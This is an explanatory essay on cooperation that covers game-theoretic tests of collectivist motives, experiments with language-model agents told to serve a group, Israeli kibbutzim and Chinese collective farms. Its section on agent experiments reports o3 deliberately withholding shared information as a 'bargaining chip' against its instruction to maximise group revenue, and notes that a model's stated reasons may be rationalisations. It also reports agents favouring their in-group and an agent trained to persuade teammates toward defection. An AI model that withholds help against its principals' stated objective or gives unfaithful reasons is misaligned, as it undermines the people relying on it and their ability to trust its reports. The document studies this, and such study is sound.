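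The first situation separates the imitator from the other two, and the second separates the collectivist. The third works because a self-interested agent expects to gain from the lottery only while it might not be chosen. If it already knows it will be a soldier, it expects −20 and has no reason to sign up. A collectivist would still sign up, because it compares the total value of victory, 90 × 10 − 10 × 20 = 700, with the 0 from surrender. In the fourth, cooperating takes 1 from the agent and gives the other player only 0.5, which lowers the total. A collectivist therefore wants to break the promise, while an agent that has bound itself to cooperate regardless of circumstances will keep it.

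The second test doesn't work in every game. If a lone cooperator gets −5, a collectivist also defects against a player who is certain to defect. Almeida gives a three-player dilemma that reveals group-mindedness in a different way. When the third player defects, the first two get 4 each if they both defect and 3 each if they both cooperate. If only one of them cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 5. Two egoists both defect and get 4 each. Two agents who care equally about each other could do worse, getting stuck cooperating for 3 each because either one switching alone would lower their combined payoff from 6 to 5.

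With people, the hardest part is creating an encounter they believe has no consequences. *Cooperation without Reputation* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1996) compared one-shot dilemmas with finitely repeated ones to separate reputation building from altruism, since only the repeated games give a selfish player a reason to build a reputation. In Manson and colleagues' surprise one-shot game, 66% of choices were cooperative, even though a random payment to one player in each group kept individual choices confidential. Some players may have been imitators who expected to see each other again on campus. Players with more psychopathic traits cooperated less with partners who had often interrupted them or with whom they had found nothing in common. Manson and colleagues interpret this as selective defection against people who seem to have little value as future partners, which is how an imitator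 would behave.

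## Language-model agents told to serve the group

People who want a language model to serve a group usually tell it to, but the model may not follow the instruction. Researchers can test this by telling a model to maximise the group's total when helping does not reduce its own reward, then measuring how much of the possible total the group obtains.

### When helping is free

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) told ten agents, all copies of one model, to maximise the system's overall revenue and to cooperate with each other. The agents play for 20 rounds and start with different pieces of information. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task requires four particular pieces. Agents can look up who holds a piece, ask for it, send pieces to others and submit finished tasks as often as they like. A finished task earns its owner $10,000. An agent that sends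 a piece earns nothing for it but loses nothing either, because it keeps a copy.

This is like a donation game in which c is 0. An individualist has no preference between sharing and withholding, while an agent with any altruism weight above zero prefers sharing. The agents also have no coordination problem to solve. The best plan is for each agent to ask every holder for what it needs, send whatever others ask for and submit each task as soon as it is ready. A simple program that followed this plan completed 204 tasks per game, which Yadav and colleagues use as the ideal.

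Gemini-2.5-Pro reached 78.9% of the ideal, o3-mini 50.4% and o3 16.9%. A group can fall short because its members don't share, or because they don't ask for what they need or submit what they finish. To separate these causes, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one version, software requested every missing piece from every holder, and the model decided whether to reply. In the other, software answered every request truthfully, and the model only had to ask and submit.

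| Model | Unaided | Requests automated | Replies automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

When replies were automated, o3 came close to the ideal, so it could do the work. Automating requests did not improve its results, which suggests that it was failing to share. Gemini-2.5-Flash, by contrast, shared readily but was bad at asking and submitting.

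### The puzzle of o3-mini

Automating requests cut o3-mini's output by two thirds, although it should only have helped. Without automation, o3-mini answered 94.6% of requests and submitted 95.4% of the tasks it was able to finish. With automation, it answered 76.5% and submitted 60.7%. These losses multiply. If an agent needs four pieces and each arrives with probability 0.765, all four arrive about 34% of the time. If it then submits 60.7% of those tasks, it completes about 21%, not far from the observed 17.2%. This rough calculation ignores repeated requests, but it shows that a moderate drop in sharing can greatly reduce output when every task needs several pieces.

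Automating requests doesn't isolate willingness to cooperate, because the model still has to submit its own tasks. Yadav and colleagues class o3-mini as unwilling to cooperate, but its written reasoning gives little support for this. Only 0.1% of its recorded thoughts explicitly mentioned withholding or bargaining, even though they came from runs in which it completed just 27 tasks on average. The automated requests may have overloaded it, since messages per game rose from roughly 450 to 820. An appendix table also gives o3-mini's unaided reply rate as 70.5% instead of 94.6%. If that figure is right, automation didn't reduce its sharing.

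The evidence of deliberate withholding is stronger for o3. Withholding or bargaining language appeared in 39.3% of its thoughts, but in none of Gemini-2.5-Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. It called one piece of information a "bargaining chip", although the game has no market. Yadav and colleagues interpret this as a deliberate strategy. But o3 also planned to wait for replies before sending anything "so I can retain what I need", even though senders keep their copies. The instructions told agents to "transfer" information, so o3 may have believed it would lose whatever it sent. A model's stated reasons may also be rationalisations.

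Across the eight models, general capability had a weak positive correlation with performance (0.16), though with so few models this is compatible with almost any relationship. The result therefore doesn't establish that more capable models cooperate less, as the paper's title suggests. Doubling the group from 10 to 20 agents had a clearer effect on some models, reducing Gemini-2.5-Pro's share of the ideal to 73% and Claude Sonnet 4's to 51%.

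### Stating the goal or stating the steps

Yadav and colleagues then tried three changes. The first added an explicit protocol telling agents to request what they need, send what others request and submit finished tasks at once. The second paid the sender $1,000 for each piece shared. The third hid the other agents' earnings. The table converts the results into fractions of the ideal.

| Model | Goal only | Protocol | Sharing bonus | Earnings hidden |
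|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 79% | 81% | 80% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 69% | 62% | 55% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 63% | 60% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 82% | 67% | 58% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 77% | 67% | 57% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 30% | 37% | 33% | 32% |
| o3 | 17% | 31% | 49% | 21% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 10% | 7% | 12% |

The protocol doubled the output of GPT-5-mini, which could already do the work when others replied, without giving agents any new reason to care about the group. Much of the gap between what agents are told to do and what they do therefore seems to come from difficulty turning a goal into actions that serve it. A collectivist agent in the strict sense would work out those actions without a protocol.

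The bonus nearly tripled o3's output, which may be evidence of self-interest, because a collectivist already had sufficient reason to share. However, a collectivist would also have responded if the agents counted the bonus as revenue, because sharing then added to the total they had been told to maximise. The third change is even harder to interpret, because it removed public notices and the agent's own earlier thoughts along with the earnings. Claude Sonnet 4's drop to 55% is within the margin of error.

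All eight models date from 2025, and newer ones may follow such instructions better. They can also serve the group against their instructions. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Fable kept choosing the group-serving action although its assigned objective favoured the selfish one.

### Strategies written for the group

Sharing was free in that experiment. Willis and colleagues studied games in which cooperation has a price, and had models write complete strategies in advance instead of choosing round by round. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each described strategies in plain language under a Collective or Selfish prompt, then translated them into code. With 512 strategies for each combination of model, prompt and game, this produced 9,216 programs. The programs played 20 rounds in groups of 4, 16, 64 or 256, and could see how many others had cooperated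 but not which ones. There were three games:

- a public goods game with a multiplier of 2
- a threshold game in which everyone receives 2 if at least half the group contributes
- a resource game in which players harvest a shared stock, such as a forest, and each takes either a single or a double share

In the resource game, the stock recovers fully if everyone takes a single share, but is permanently depleted after one round if everyone takes a double share.

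Willis and colleagues first ran each program against every possible sequence of opponents' choices in a short four-player game. The table gives the average cooperation rates under the Collective prompt, then under the Selfish prompt.

| Model | Public goods | Threshold | Resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68%, 8% | 79%, 19% | 51%, 28% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 39%, 14% | 70%, 22% | 33%, 12% |
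| GPT-5.4 Mini | 67%, 9% | 91%, 24% | 67%, 15% |

The prompt clearly changed behaviour, but many of the Collective strategies were conditional. In the public goods game, Gemini's were closest on average to contributing only if all three other players had done so in the previous round. Claude's and GPT's were closer to contributing if at least one had. Each contribution adds 1 to the group's total whatever the others do, so a collectivist might withhold only to put pressure on free riders. Yet Gemini's Collective strategies were especially likely to defect in the final round, when such pressure can no longer have any effect.

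The wording of the prompt also mattered. Willis and colleagues used four synonyms for the Collective prompt: altruistic, benevolent, collective and prosocial. In the resource game, for all three models, the strategies written for "collective" were more like the Selfish strategies than like those written for the other three words.

### How many collectivists a group needs

Willis and colleagues next mixed each model's Collective and Selfish strategies in different proportions. They measured welfare on a scale from 0% (the lowest total possible in each game) to 100% (the highest).

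In the public goods game, welfare collapsed for Claude and GPT when the share of Collective strategies fell to around 40%. Below that level, too few players contributed for the conditional strategies to keep contributing. All-Selfish groups of GPT strategies came close to the worst possible result. Gemini's groups did well even when every strategy was Selfish, because many of those strategies began by cooperating. Gemini therefore had the most robust groups, although its Collective strategies were the least cooperative.

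Gemini's advantage reversed in the resource game. Its groups of four did well with any mixture of strategies, but in groups of 64 even an all-Collective population reached only 50%. Claude's and GPT's Collective strategies did well in groups of every size.

In the threshold game, welfare was highest when about half the strategies were Collective, and it fell as that share rose further. Take a group of 64, which needs 32 contributors:

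| Contributors | Total payoff per round | Welfare on the 0–100% scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 24% |
| 31 | 33 | 0% |
| 32 | 160 | 100% |
| 64 | 128 | 75% |

As in the four-player version, contributions beyond the threshold add nothing, and groups of Collective strategies made many of them. Without communication, they could hardly have hit the threshold of 32 exactly, but they could have come closer. If each player contributed with probability 0.65, the group would almost always reach the threshold and average a total of about 150, or 92% on the scale. In the Collective strategies, serving the group meant contributing, even when the group would have gained from some members holding back.

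### When users copy what pays

A person choosing an AI assistant may copy whatever has worked for others. To model this, Willis and colleagues gave each of 512 simulated users one of the three models and one of the two prompts. After each set of games, every user compared payoffs with a randomly chosen other user and copied that user's choice with probability:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(other's payoff − own payoff)))

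A user copies an equally successful peer half the time and, because payoffs run from 0 to 1, a more successful peer at most 73% of the time. Users also occasionally switch at random. The table gives averages over the last 100 of 2,000 generations.

| Game | Collective share, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective share, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
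| Threshold | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

In the threshold game, a group of 64 scores 24% when nobody contributes. The 23% score is therefore not a partial success, and the few remaining contributors were slightly lowering the total.

Willis and colleagues suggest that cooperation survived better in small groups because some groups of four happened to contain only Collective users, and these did very well. One of their own checks casts doubt on this. When each user played 16 games per generation instead of four, lucky groupings should have mattered less, but the results hardly changed. Another likely reason is that contributing to the public good lowers a player's own payoff by almost twice as much in a group of 64 as in a group of four. Conditional strategies can also detect a single defection much more easily in a small group. In the resource game, part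 of the explanation is that users converged on Gemini, which did well in small groups under either prompt.

Stronger selection generally reduced the Collective share further. Users in the simulation could not identify cheats, communicate or make agreements. In CoopEval, by contrast, selection favoured cooperation once games were repeated or players had mediators or contracts. The simulation's strategies were also fixed in advance, and its models were small and used low reasoning effort. The results therefore show what imitation leads to without supporting institutions, and don't predict what users of stronger assistants will do.

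### Fair shares whatever the stakes

Models may contribute by default as well as on instruction. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.20, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite in a threshold game with an adjustable risk of loss. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If they contribute less than 120 in total, they lose their remaining savings with probability p. The prompt didn't specify whose payoff to maximise.

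If nobody contributes, the group keeps an expected 240 × (1 − p), while just meeting the target leaves it with 120. A collectivist who doesn't mind risk would therefore want the group to contribute only if p is above 1/2. Yet four of the five models contributed about an equal share, 20 units each, at every positive level of risk. Four of the five also contributed when the risk was zero, which neither self-interest nor concern for the group can explain, because contributions then only destroy money.

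Several models correctly identified which plan paid more at different levels of risk when asked separately, but their contributions barely changed with the risk. Telling the models that only their own cash mattered reduced most of the zero-risk contributions. Under that instruction, only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed little at low risk and its fair share at high risk. The others looked like good collectivists at high risk because their fixed habit of paying a fair share happened to suit those conditions.

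The effects of copying depended on whom the models were compared with. Players in the same group share the same outcome, so whoever contributes less always ends up with at least as much as the rest. When the whole population was one group of six, selection favoured the smallest contributor and reduced the group's success. When 30 agents mixed at random in groups of six and the risk was moderate or high, selection favoured a model that contributed exactly its fair share, because low contributors caused their own groups to fail more often. A large population can therefore favour cooperation, even though large groups worked against it in the simulations of Willis and colleagues.

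### Which group an agent favours

An agent can also serve a narrower group than its designer intended. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) placed eight agents in two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold. For ten rounds, each agent divided ten points between one member of its own group and one member of the other. Chen then tested the agents in single decisions, with and without group labels and with and without the record of earlier rounds.

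Earlier experiments found that a label alone produces strong favouritism, but the agents couldn't keep any points for themselves, an option Chen added. The table shows how many more points, out of ten, agents gave their own group than the other because of the label alone, and how many the shared history added to that difference.

| Model | Label, can't keep points | Label, can keep points | History, can keep points |
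|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6.2 | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| o3 | 4.5 | 1.3 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.6 | 2.3 | 7.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 4.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.1 |

When favouritism required a sacrifice, the label mattered much less and the history much more. The history effect was positive in 13 of the 15 OpenAI models tested, and it extended to strangers with the same label. Chen attributes this to conformity, with agents treating each group as they have seen their own group treat it. Chen tested this explanation with artificial histories. Favouritism nearly vanished when the agent's group had treated everyone equally, and it reversed when the group had favoured outsiders. Eleven models also preferred a generous outsider to a stingy member of their own group, while the four smallest preferred the group member.

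The even splits of the newest models are encouraging, but GPT-6 Astra responded strongly to an artificial history of polarised groups. It may have kept splitting evenly in the ordinary runs because the other agents, all copies of itself, also split evenly and gave it no bias to copy. Rewriting the prompt in plain prose eliminated the history effect in GPT-4.1-mini, but the effect persisted in nine stronger models under every rewording tested.

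Favouritism doesn't reduce the total here, because every division adds up to ten. It would reduce the total if helping created value, as it does in Hammond and Axelrod's simulation, where ethnocentric agents left the whole population smaller than humanitarian agents would have.

### One persuasive cooperator

If agents copy what they see, a single cooperator might influence the rest. In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained one agent on examples of cooperative argument. They used a game in which two teams of five discuss each move and then vote on whether to cooperate with the other team. The basic payoffs are those of the donation game with b = 9 and c = 3, with 3 subtracted from each payoff, and the stakes rise in three of the ten rounds. A team that cooperates lowers its own payoff but raises the two teams' combined payoff, so a cooperator has to persuade its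 teammates to serve both teams rather than only their own.

Teams of five ordinary Qwen3-14B agents cooperated 24.8% of the time. Replacing one agent with a trained copy raised this to 62.2%, and replacing all five raised it to 95.6%. Training on general reasoning problems had no comparable effect. When the single trained agent could state its vote but give no reasons, the team cooperated 38% of the time, so the agent's reasons account for most of the improvement from adding it.

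The results behind these averages varied widely with the story used to present the game. In separate tests, one trained agent raised cooperation from 38% to 80% in a story about sharing computer chips, but only from 32% to 36% in one about a trade war. In teams of ten or fifteen, one trained agent raised cooperation to at least 98% in both stories. Hsing and colleagues suggest that each argument reaches more teammates in a larger team, and that some of those teammates then repeat it.

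After teams with three trained agents had settled into full cooperation, the researchers replaced those agents with ordinary ones, and cooperation fell only to 82.5%. But the teams could still see the previous round's result, so they may have been repeating what had worked without having adopted new values.

Influence was much weaker when agents met in pairs. In a simulated economy where agents had to trade to survive, ordinary agents succeeded in about 35% of their trades with each other when no trained agents were present, and in only 38% when trained agents made up half the population. Persuasion can also reduce cooperation, as when one agent trained to argue for defection cut it from 62% to 13% among Llama-3.1-8B agents. Hsing and colleagues removed examples of retaliation from the cooperative training data, so it is unclear how well a team would fare if its persuasive member kept urging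 it to cooperate with a team that always defects.

### From games to real tasks

These results matter more if behaviour in games predicts how well models work together. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) tested 41 open-weight models with up to 70 billion parameters. Each model played six games and then worked in teams that analysed data and wrote scientific reports on a shared budget. The researchers scored the reports from 0 to 1 for accuracy, quality and completeness, and adjusted for the models' size and general ability. The table shows how the scores differed for a model one standard deviation higher on each behaviour.

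| Behaviour in games | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort when the lowest effort sets everyone's reward | +0.02 | −0.04 | −0.10 |
| Contributions to own group's public good | −0.05 | +0.15 | −0.27 |
| Use of a shared budget for joint production | −0.02 | −0.16 | −0.23 |
| Taking from a common resource | −0.07 | +0.65 | No clear effect |
| Taking from it when others can punish | +0.02 | −0.52 | +0.31 |

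Kumar and colleagues conclude that cooperative behaviour in games predicts teamwork, but their results are mixed. Models that contributed more to the public good produced less accurate and less complete reports. The last two rows show large, opposite effects on quality, possibly because the two behaviours are closely related, which makes their separate effects hard to estimate.

Only the use of a shared budget was associated with worse reports on all three measures, and it is not a simple measure of selfishness. Players in that game draw on the budget to improve their own part of a joint product. Under the game's formula, if everyone in the two groups of five draws the same amount, the project succeeds only when each draws at least 6 out of a possible 10. A player who draws very little saves money but makes the project fail. The games may still be useful for screening models, since all six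 take about a minute and a half, but a high cooperation score doesn't reliably identify a good teammate.

Language-model agents can cooperate at realistic levels without making decisions as people do. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) used nine models to repeat a large human experiment in which people played a Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours in a network. The best-matching model, a version of Llama 4, reproduced the early decline in cooperation and its later levelling off. On a regular grid, it cooperated 29% of the time, compared with 37% for people. But people differed from each other far more than the model's agents did, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points against 7, and they responded differently to what their neighbours had done. Such simulations are therefore a poor substitute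 for evidence from human groups.

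## Communes and collective farms: work, monitoring and exit

A commune of pure collectivists would need few rules about work. Its members would work as hard for equal pay as for pay tied to output, and none would take a better-paid job elsewhere if the group lost more than the leaver gained. Real collectives have members with mixed motives, so they have variously selected their members, watched them work, punished slackers and made leaving difficult. Israeli kibbutzim, Chinese collective farms and American communes combined these measures differently, with different results.

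### Equal pay as insurance

A kibbutz is a voluntary Israeli community whose members traditionally owned everything in common and received equal shares of its income, whatever their ability or effort. Young immigrants, many of them socialists from eastern Europe, founded the first one, Degania, in 1910. By 1995 there were 268 kibbutzim with 120,000 members, and most had 200 to 600 members.

Abramitzky (2007), in *The Limits of Equality*, shows that self-interested people could have chosen equal sharing as insurance, although observers usually explain it by ideology. In his model, people give their property to the group when they join, before they know how productive they will be. Once they learn their ability, they may leave, but they can't take their property with them.

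Suppose half the members turn out to be able to earn 10 and the other half 4, whether they stay or leave. Without any common property, equal shares would be 7, and the productive half would leave to earn 10. If each member has contributed property worth 3, equal shares are 10 and nobody gains by leaving. In general, if K is the property per member, H the higher income and L the lower one, equal pay keeps everyone when:

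K ≥ (H − L) / 2

With less property than that, the group must pay productive members 10 to keep them and divide what remains among the others.

| Property per member | Pay of productive members | Pay of the others |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 1 | 10 | 6 |
| 2 | 10 | 8 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 |

Joining can suit a selfish person who dislikes risk. Someone with property worth 3 who stays out has an equal chance of ending up with 13 or 7, while joining guarantees 10.

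Individualists can therefore adopt the same pay rule as collectivists, but the rule is easier to undo among individualists. If the higher income rises from 10 to 14, they keep equal pay only if property is worth at least 5 per member. Collectivists would keep sharing even with less property, because in the model a member produces the same amount inside and outside, so leaving would not raise total output.

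### Who left and who joined

In the model, the most productive members have the strongest reason to leave. Abramitzky tested this with records of people who appeared in both the 1983 and 1995 Israeli censuses. Kibbutzim still paid their members equally during this period. Over 20% of those living in a kibbutz in 1983 had left by 1995. A high-school education raised the chance of leaving by 9.8 percentage points. People in highly skilled jobs were over 8 points more likely to leave, and people in low-skilled jobs over 9 points less likely. Former members who moved to cities earned more than similar people who had grown up there.

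Educated people leave villages in many countries, so their leaving kibbutzim doesn't by itself prove that equal pay was the reason. But leavers differed from stayers more in kibbutzim than in other rural parts of Israel, which suggests that equal pay contributed.

Equal pay also attracts people who expect to earn little elsewhere. City residents who joined a kibbutz had earned about 20% less beforehand than those who didn't join. Abramitzky's related study, *Testing Self-Selection in Migration*, finds this pattern especially among the more educated. A likely reason is that kibbutzim could check an applicant's education more easily than their earning power. Only 90 of the nearly 17,000 city residents in the sample joined, so the estimates for joiners are based on a small group.

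Kibbutzim dealt with both problems. They took many early recruits from youth movements and army units, whose members were young and had similar prospects. Individual applicants lived in the kibbutz for a trial period of one or two years before the members voted on whether to admit them. From the mid-1980s, a central organisation also rejected applicants with especially little education or skill.

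Kibbutzim discouraged members from leaving mainly by holding property in common. Members had no house to sell and no savings to take with them, and their parents had nothing to give them. Abramitzky told Stanford Magazine that leavers could take their brains but not their house or their share of the swimming pool. For many years kibbutzim also didn't allow members to attend college. By the 1970s they permitted useful subjects such as agronomy, but not law, which would have been just as valuable in a city. Limiting what members could do elsewhere made equal sharing more secure.

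Kibbutzim also tried to change what their members wanted. They raised children in communal houses and taught them to put the group first. This is the closest that real collectives come to programming an agent with a new objective, and it had limited success. Each generation was less committed to the ideology than the one before, partly because its members were born into a kibbutz rather than choosing to join one.

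### Did members work less?

In an average-sized kibbutz of 440 members, equal sharing gives each member less than a quarter of 1% of what their extra effort produces, so pure individualists would barely work, as in Holmström's team problem. But in all four Israeli censuses between 1961 and 1995, kibbutz members worked longer hours on average than Jewish Israelis in cities or in other rural areas.

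People can work long hours and still work carelessly. In a 2005 survey, after many kibbutzim had introduced unequal pay, members of the more equal ones rated their community's work ethic lower, even among communities of similar wealth. They rated its social atmosphere and cultural life higher. These ratings are opinions, not measurements of effort, and kibbutzim with a weak work ethic may have differed in other ways. But long hours could coexist with careless work if neighbours can see who turns up more easily than they can see how well each person works.

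Kibbutzim rarely expelled or fined anyone. They relied on social pressure, which was strong because members worked, ate and raised their children alongside the same few hundred people. A veteran of Degania remembered a man who had shirked. Nobody said a word to him, but the atmosphere around him in the dining hall that evening made him leave the next morning. Members also rewarded hard workers by choosing them for leadership posts, which rotated every few years.

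This kind of monitoring costs little money, but members lose a lot of privacy. Abramitzky suggests that the lack of privacy may explain why most Israelis never wanted to live in a kibbutz. A measure of group welfare that counts only income would leave out this loss.

### The debt crisis and the end of equal pay

A financial crisis in the 1980s made it possible to compare the effects of wealth and ideology. Kibbutzim had borrowed heavily while high inflation was reducing the real value of their debts. When the government acted to stop inflation in 1985, interest rates rose sharply and many kibbutzim could not repay their loans. Kibbutzim had previously guaranteed each other's debts and kept their living standards similar. New regulations ended this guarantee, so each kibbutz had to depend on its own wealth. Abramitzky argues that how much a kibbutz lost depended largely on luck, such as when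 it had taken out its loans.

Many kibbutzim later moved to unequal pay. Some made small changes, while others adopted a "safety net" model, in which members' incomes depended largely on their own earnings but members still supported low earners. By 2004 only about 15% of kibbutzim had kept full equal sharing.

Abramitzky compared 184 kibbutzim. He measured ideology by how many members voted for socialist parties, how far that vote had declined, and whether the kibbutz belonged to Artzi, the more socialist of the two main kibbutz movements. The table shows his estimates of how each difference changed the chance that a kibbutz kept full equal sharing.

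| Difference between kibbutzim | Chance of keeping equal sharing |
|---|---|
| Wealth one standard deviation higher | Up from 13.6% to 25.8% |
| Ideology score one standard deviation higher | Up from 12.1% to 19.2% |
| Belonging to Artzi | Up from 13.5% to 23% |

Wealth alone accounted for 14% of the variation in how equally kibbutzim paid their members, ideology alone for 6%, and the two together for 17%. Wealthier kibbutzim had also lost fewer members while pay was still equal, but measures of socialist voting had no clear relationship with departures. Abramitzky concludes that ideology and economic factors both mattered, but that economic factors mattered more.

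The ranking is less secure than the finding that both mattered. Votes and movement membership only roughly measure how much people care about each other, and a rough measure usually explains less than an accurate one would. All the kibbutzim also began with unusually committed founders, so the data can't show how equal sharing would fare without them. Luck may not account for all the differences in debt, since a badly run kibbutz might have borrowed recklessly and also had a weak work ethic.

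Kibbutzim with older members tended to pay less equally, even though retired people lose when pay depends on work. Abramitzky's explanation is that older members depended on the earnings of younger members and would have lost more if the younger members had left. Smaller kibbutzim were no more likely than larger ones to keep equal pay. He suggests that even the largest, with about 1,000 members, were small enough for social pressure to work.

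The crisis is mainly a test of a collectivist rule, but it also gives some evidence about motives. If all members had been collectivists, they would not have needed common property to keep them together, so losing it should have had little effect on how they shared their income. It had a clear effect, which suggests that enough members, or enough of those the kibbutz most wanted to keep, cared considerably about their own income. The comparison doesn't show whether equal sharing made the average member better or worse off, because the kibbutzim that kept it were also the ones that had stayed rich.

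### Paying by work points

Chinese collective farms lacked the selection that helped kibbutzim, because the state organised almost the entire rural population into them, whatever people's motives. By the 1970s most villagers worked in production teams about the size of a village. They earned work points for each day or task, and at the end of the year the team divided its remaining income in proportion to the points.

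Work points differ from equal sharing because they reward recorded work. How well they do so depends on how closely the records match members' actual effort. Suppose the ten individualists in Holmström's team problem divide a fraction m of their output in proportion to true effort, and the rest equally. A member who adds one unit of output then receives:

m + (1 − m) / 10

| Fraction that follows effort, m | Effort each | Team's surplus |
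|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 3.99 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 |

Even moderately accurate records would recover most of the possible surplus, but farm work is hard to observe. People are spread across many fields, careless weeding looks much like careful weeding until the harvest, and bad weather can ruin the crops of diligent workers. Closer supervision also takes workers away from farming. Sun and Chen, in *Measuring the Effects of Decollectivization on China's Agricultural Growth*, cite an estimate by Dong and Dow that monitoring took 10–20% of the teams' labour time.

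Under the household responsibility system, which replaced the teams' joint farming, each family farmed its own plot, met fixed obligations to the state and the collective, and kept all of any additional output. This was only partly a change from collectivism to individualism, because families also share what they produce. But a family is small, its members usually care about each other, and they can easily see who is working.

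The system first appeared in Anhui province in late 1978, after a severe drought. About 1% of production teams had adopted it by the end of 1979, and 98% had by the end of 1983.

### How much household farming added

Chinese agriculture grew by 7.7% a year between 1978 and 1984, compared with 2.9% a year between 1952 and 1978. But household contracts were only one of the changes in this period. In 1979 the state raised the average price it paid for crops by 22%, and the price for crops sold above the compulsory quota by 41%. Farmers also used more fertiliser and better seeds. The use of modern farm inputs had been increasing since the 1960s and kept increasing during the reforms (Gao, 2017).

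Lin (1992), in *Rural Reforms and Agricultural Growth in China*, separated these influences by comparing provinces that adopted household farming at different times. He found that household farming accounted for about half of the growth in output between 1978 and 1984. Higher state prices also raised output, mainly because they led farmers to change how much labour, fertiliser and other inputs they used.

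McMillan, Zhu and Whalley used national figures and a model of how hard peasants would choose to work to calculate what fraction of the value of any extra work peasants had received under the old system. According to Sun and Chen, this approach attributed 78% of the growth in productivity to household farming and 22% to higher prices. The 78% is higher than Lin's figure partly because it is a share of productivity growth, which excludes growth from using more inputs. The method also assumed that farming technology had not changed, so some of the gains attributed to household farming may have come from better seeds.

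Sun and Chen review several other estimates, including those by Carolus, by Fan, by Huang and Rozelle, and by Zhang and Carter.

| Study | Share due to household farming or wider reforms | What the share refers to |
|---|---|---|
| McMillan and colleagues | 78% | Productivity growth, 1978–84 |
| Lin | About 50% | Output growth, 1978–84 |
| Zhang and Carter | About 38% (all economic reforms) | Growth in grain output, 1980–85 |
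| Huang and Rozelle | 30% (institutional reform) | Growth in rice yields, 1978–84 |
| Fan | 27% (institutional change) | Output growth, 1965–86 |
| Carolus | At most 20% | Growth in the value of crops |

Some critics doubt that household farming had a large effect. Carl Riskin argued that before the reforms, teams had underreported their harvests to reduce their quotas, so part of the apparent growth was more honest reporting. Chris Bramall found that in Sichuan province, grain yields grew no faster in counties that switched early than in those that switched late. Other critics point out that growth slowed in the late 1980s, when every province was using the new system. Sun and Chen reply that better incentives would raise effort once, not every year.

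The economist Xu found a timing problem in Lin's method. Lin compared each year's harvest with the share of teams that had switched by the end of that year, which included some teams that switched after the harvest. When Xu used the previous year's share instead, the effect was no longer statistically significant.

Sun and Chen tried to settle the dispute with improved data on 28 provinces from 1970 to 1987. They, too, used the previous year's share. Since provinces that expected to gain might have switched earlier, they looked only at the part of the change that past droughts and floods could predict. Bad weather encouraged villages to abandon collective farming, and Sun and Chen assumed that it affected the next year's harvest only through that switch. In their preferred estimate, a complete switch raised output by about 31%, with a margin of error from 17% to 46%. Lin's original estimate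 corresponds to about 21%.

The assumption about weather is questionable, because a drought might also reduce the next harvest by killing draught animals or using up stored seed. Sun and Chen's method also didn't work when they adjusted for everything that affected the whole country in a given year, as Lin and Xu had done. The provinces switched at such similar times that the calendar year alone explains 93% of the variation in adoption. Sun and Chen therefore dropped this adjustment and controlled directly for prices, fertiliser, irrigation and several other factors. Any other nationwide improvement in those years could still be inflating their result.

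Household contracts therefore probably raised output substantially, but nobody has established by how much. The switch is still a better test of rules than the kibbutz, because the same villagers farmed the same land before and after it. A large response to household contracts also suggests that most villagers were not collectivists towards their ten-person team, since a collectivist would have worked at full effort under any system of work points.

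Collective farming may still have been better at large shared projects. Sun and Chen find higher output in provinces where a larger share of the land was irrigated, and collectives had built many of the irrigation works. Bai and Kung suggest that these works later helped to end collective farming. Irrigation gave villages less reason to stay together when bad weather struck, and those with more of it abandoned collective farming faster.

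### Losing the right to leave

Lin argued in 1990 that banning people from leaving cooperatives helped cause the collapse of Chinese farming between 1958 and 1961, which led to a catastrophic famine. Since nobody could supervise farm work well, cooperatives depended on members keeping an informal promise to work hard. If some broke it, the others could go back to farming alone, and everyone would lose the benefits of working together. When the state made membership compulsory in 1958, that threat disappeared, and members lost their reason to keep the promise.

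The argument is an application of the theory of repeated games, but the theory doesn't clearly support it. Take the ten-person team again, and suppose each unit of effort produces 1.2 when people work together and 1 when they farm alone. The yearly payoffs, after subtracting the burden of the work, are:

| Situation | Payoff per person |
|---|---|
| Everyone works hard together | 0.72 |
| Everyone farms alone | 0.50 |
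| Everyone slacks in the collective | 0.14 |
| One person slacks while the other nine work hard | 1.30 for the slacker |

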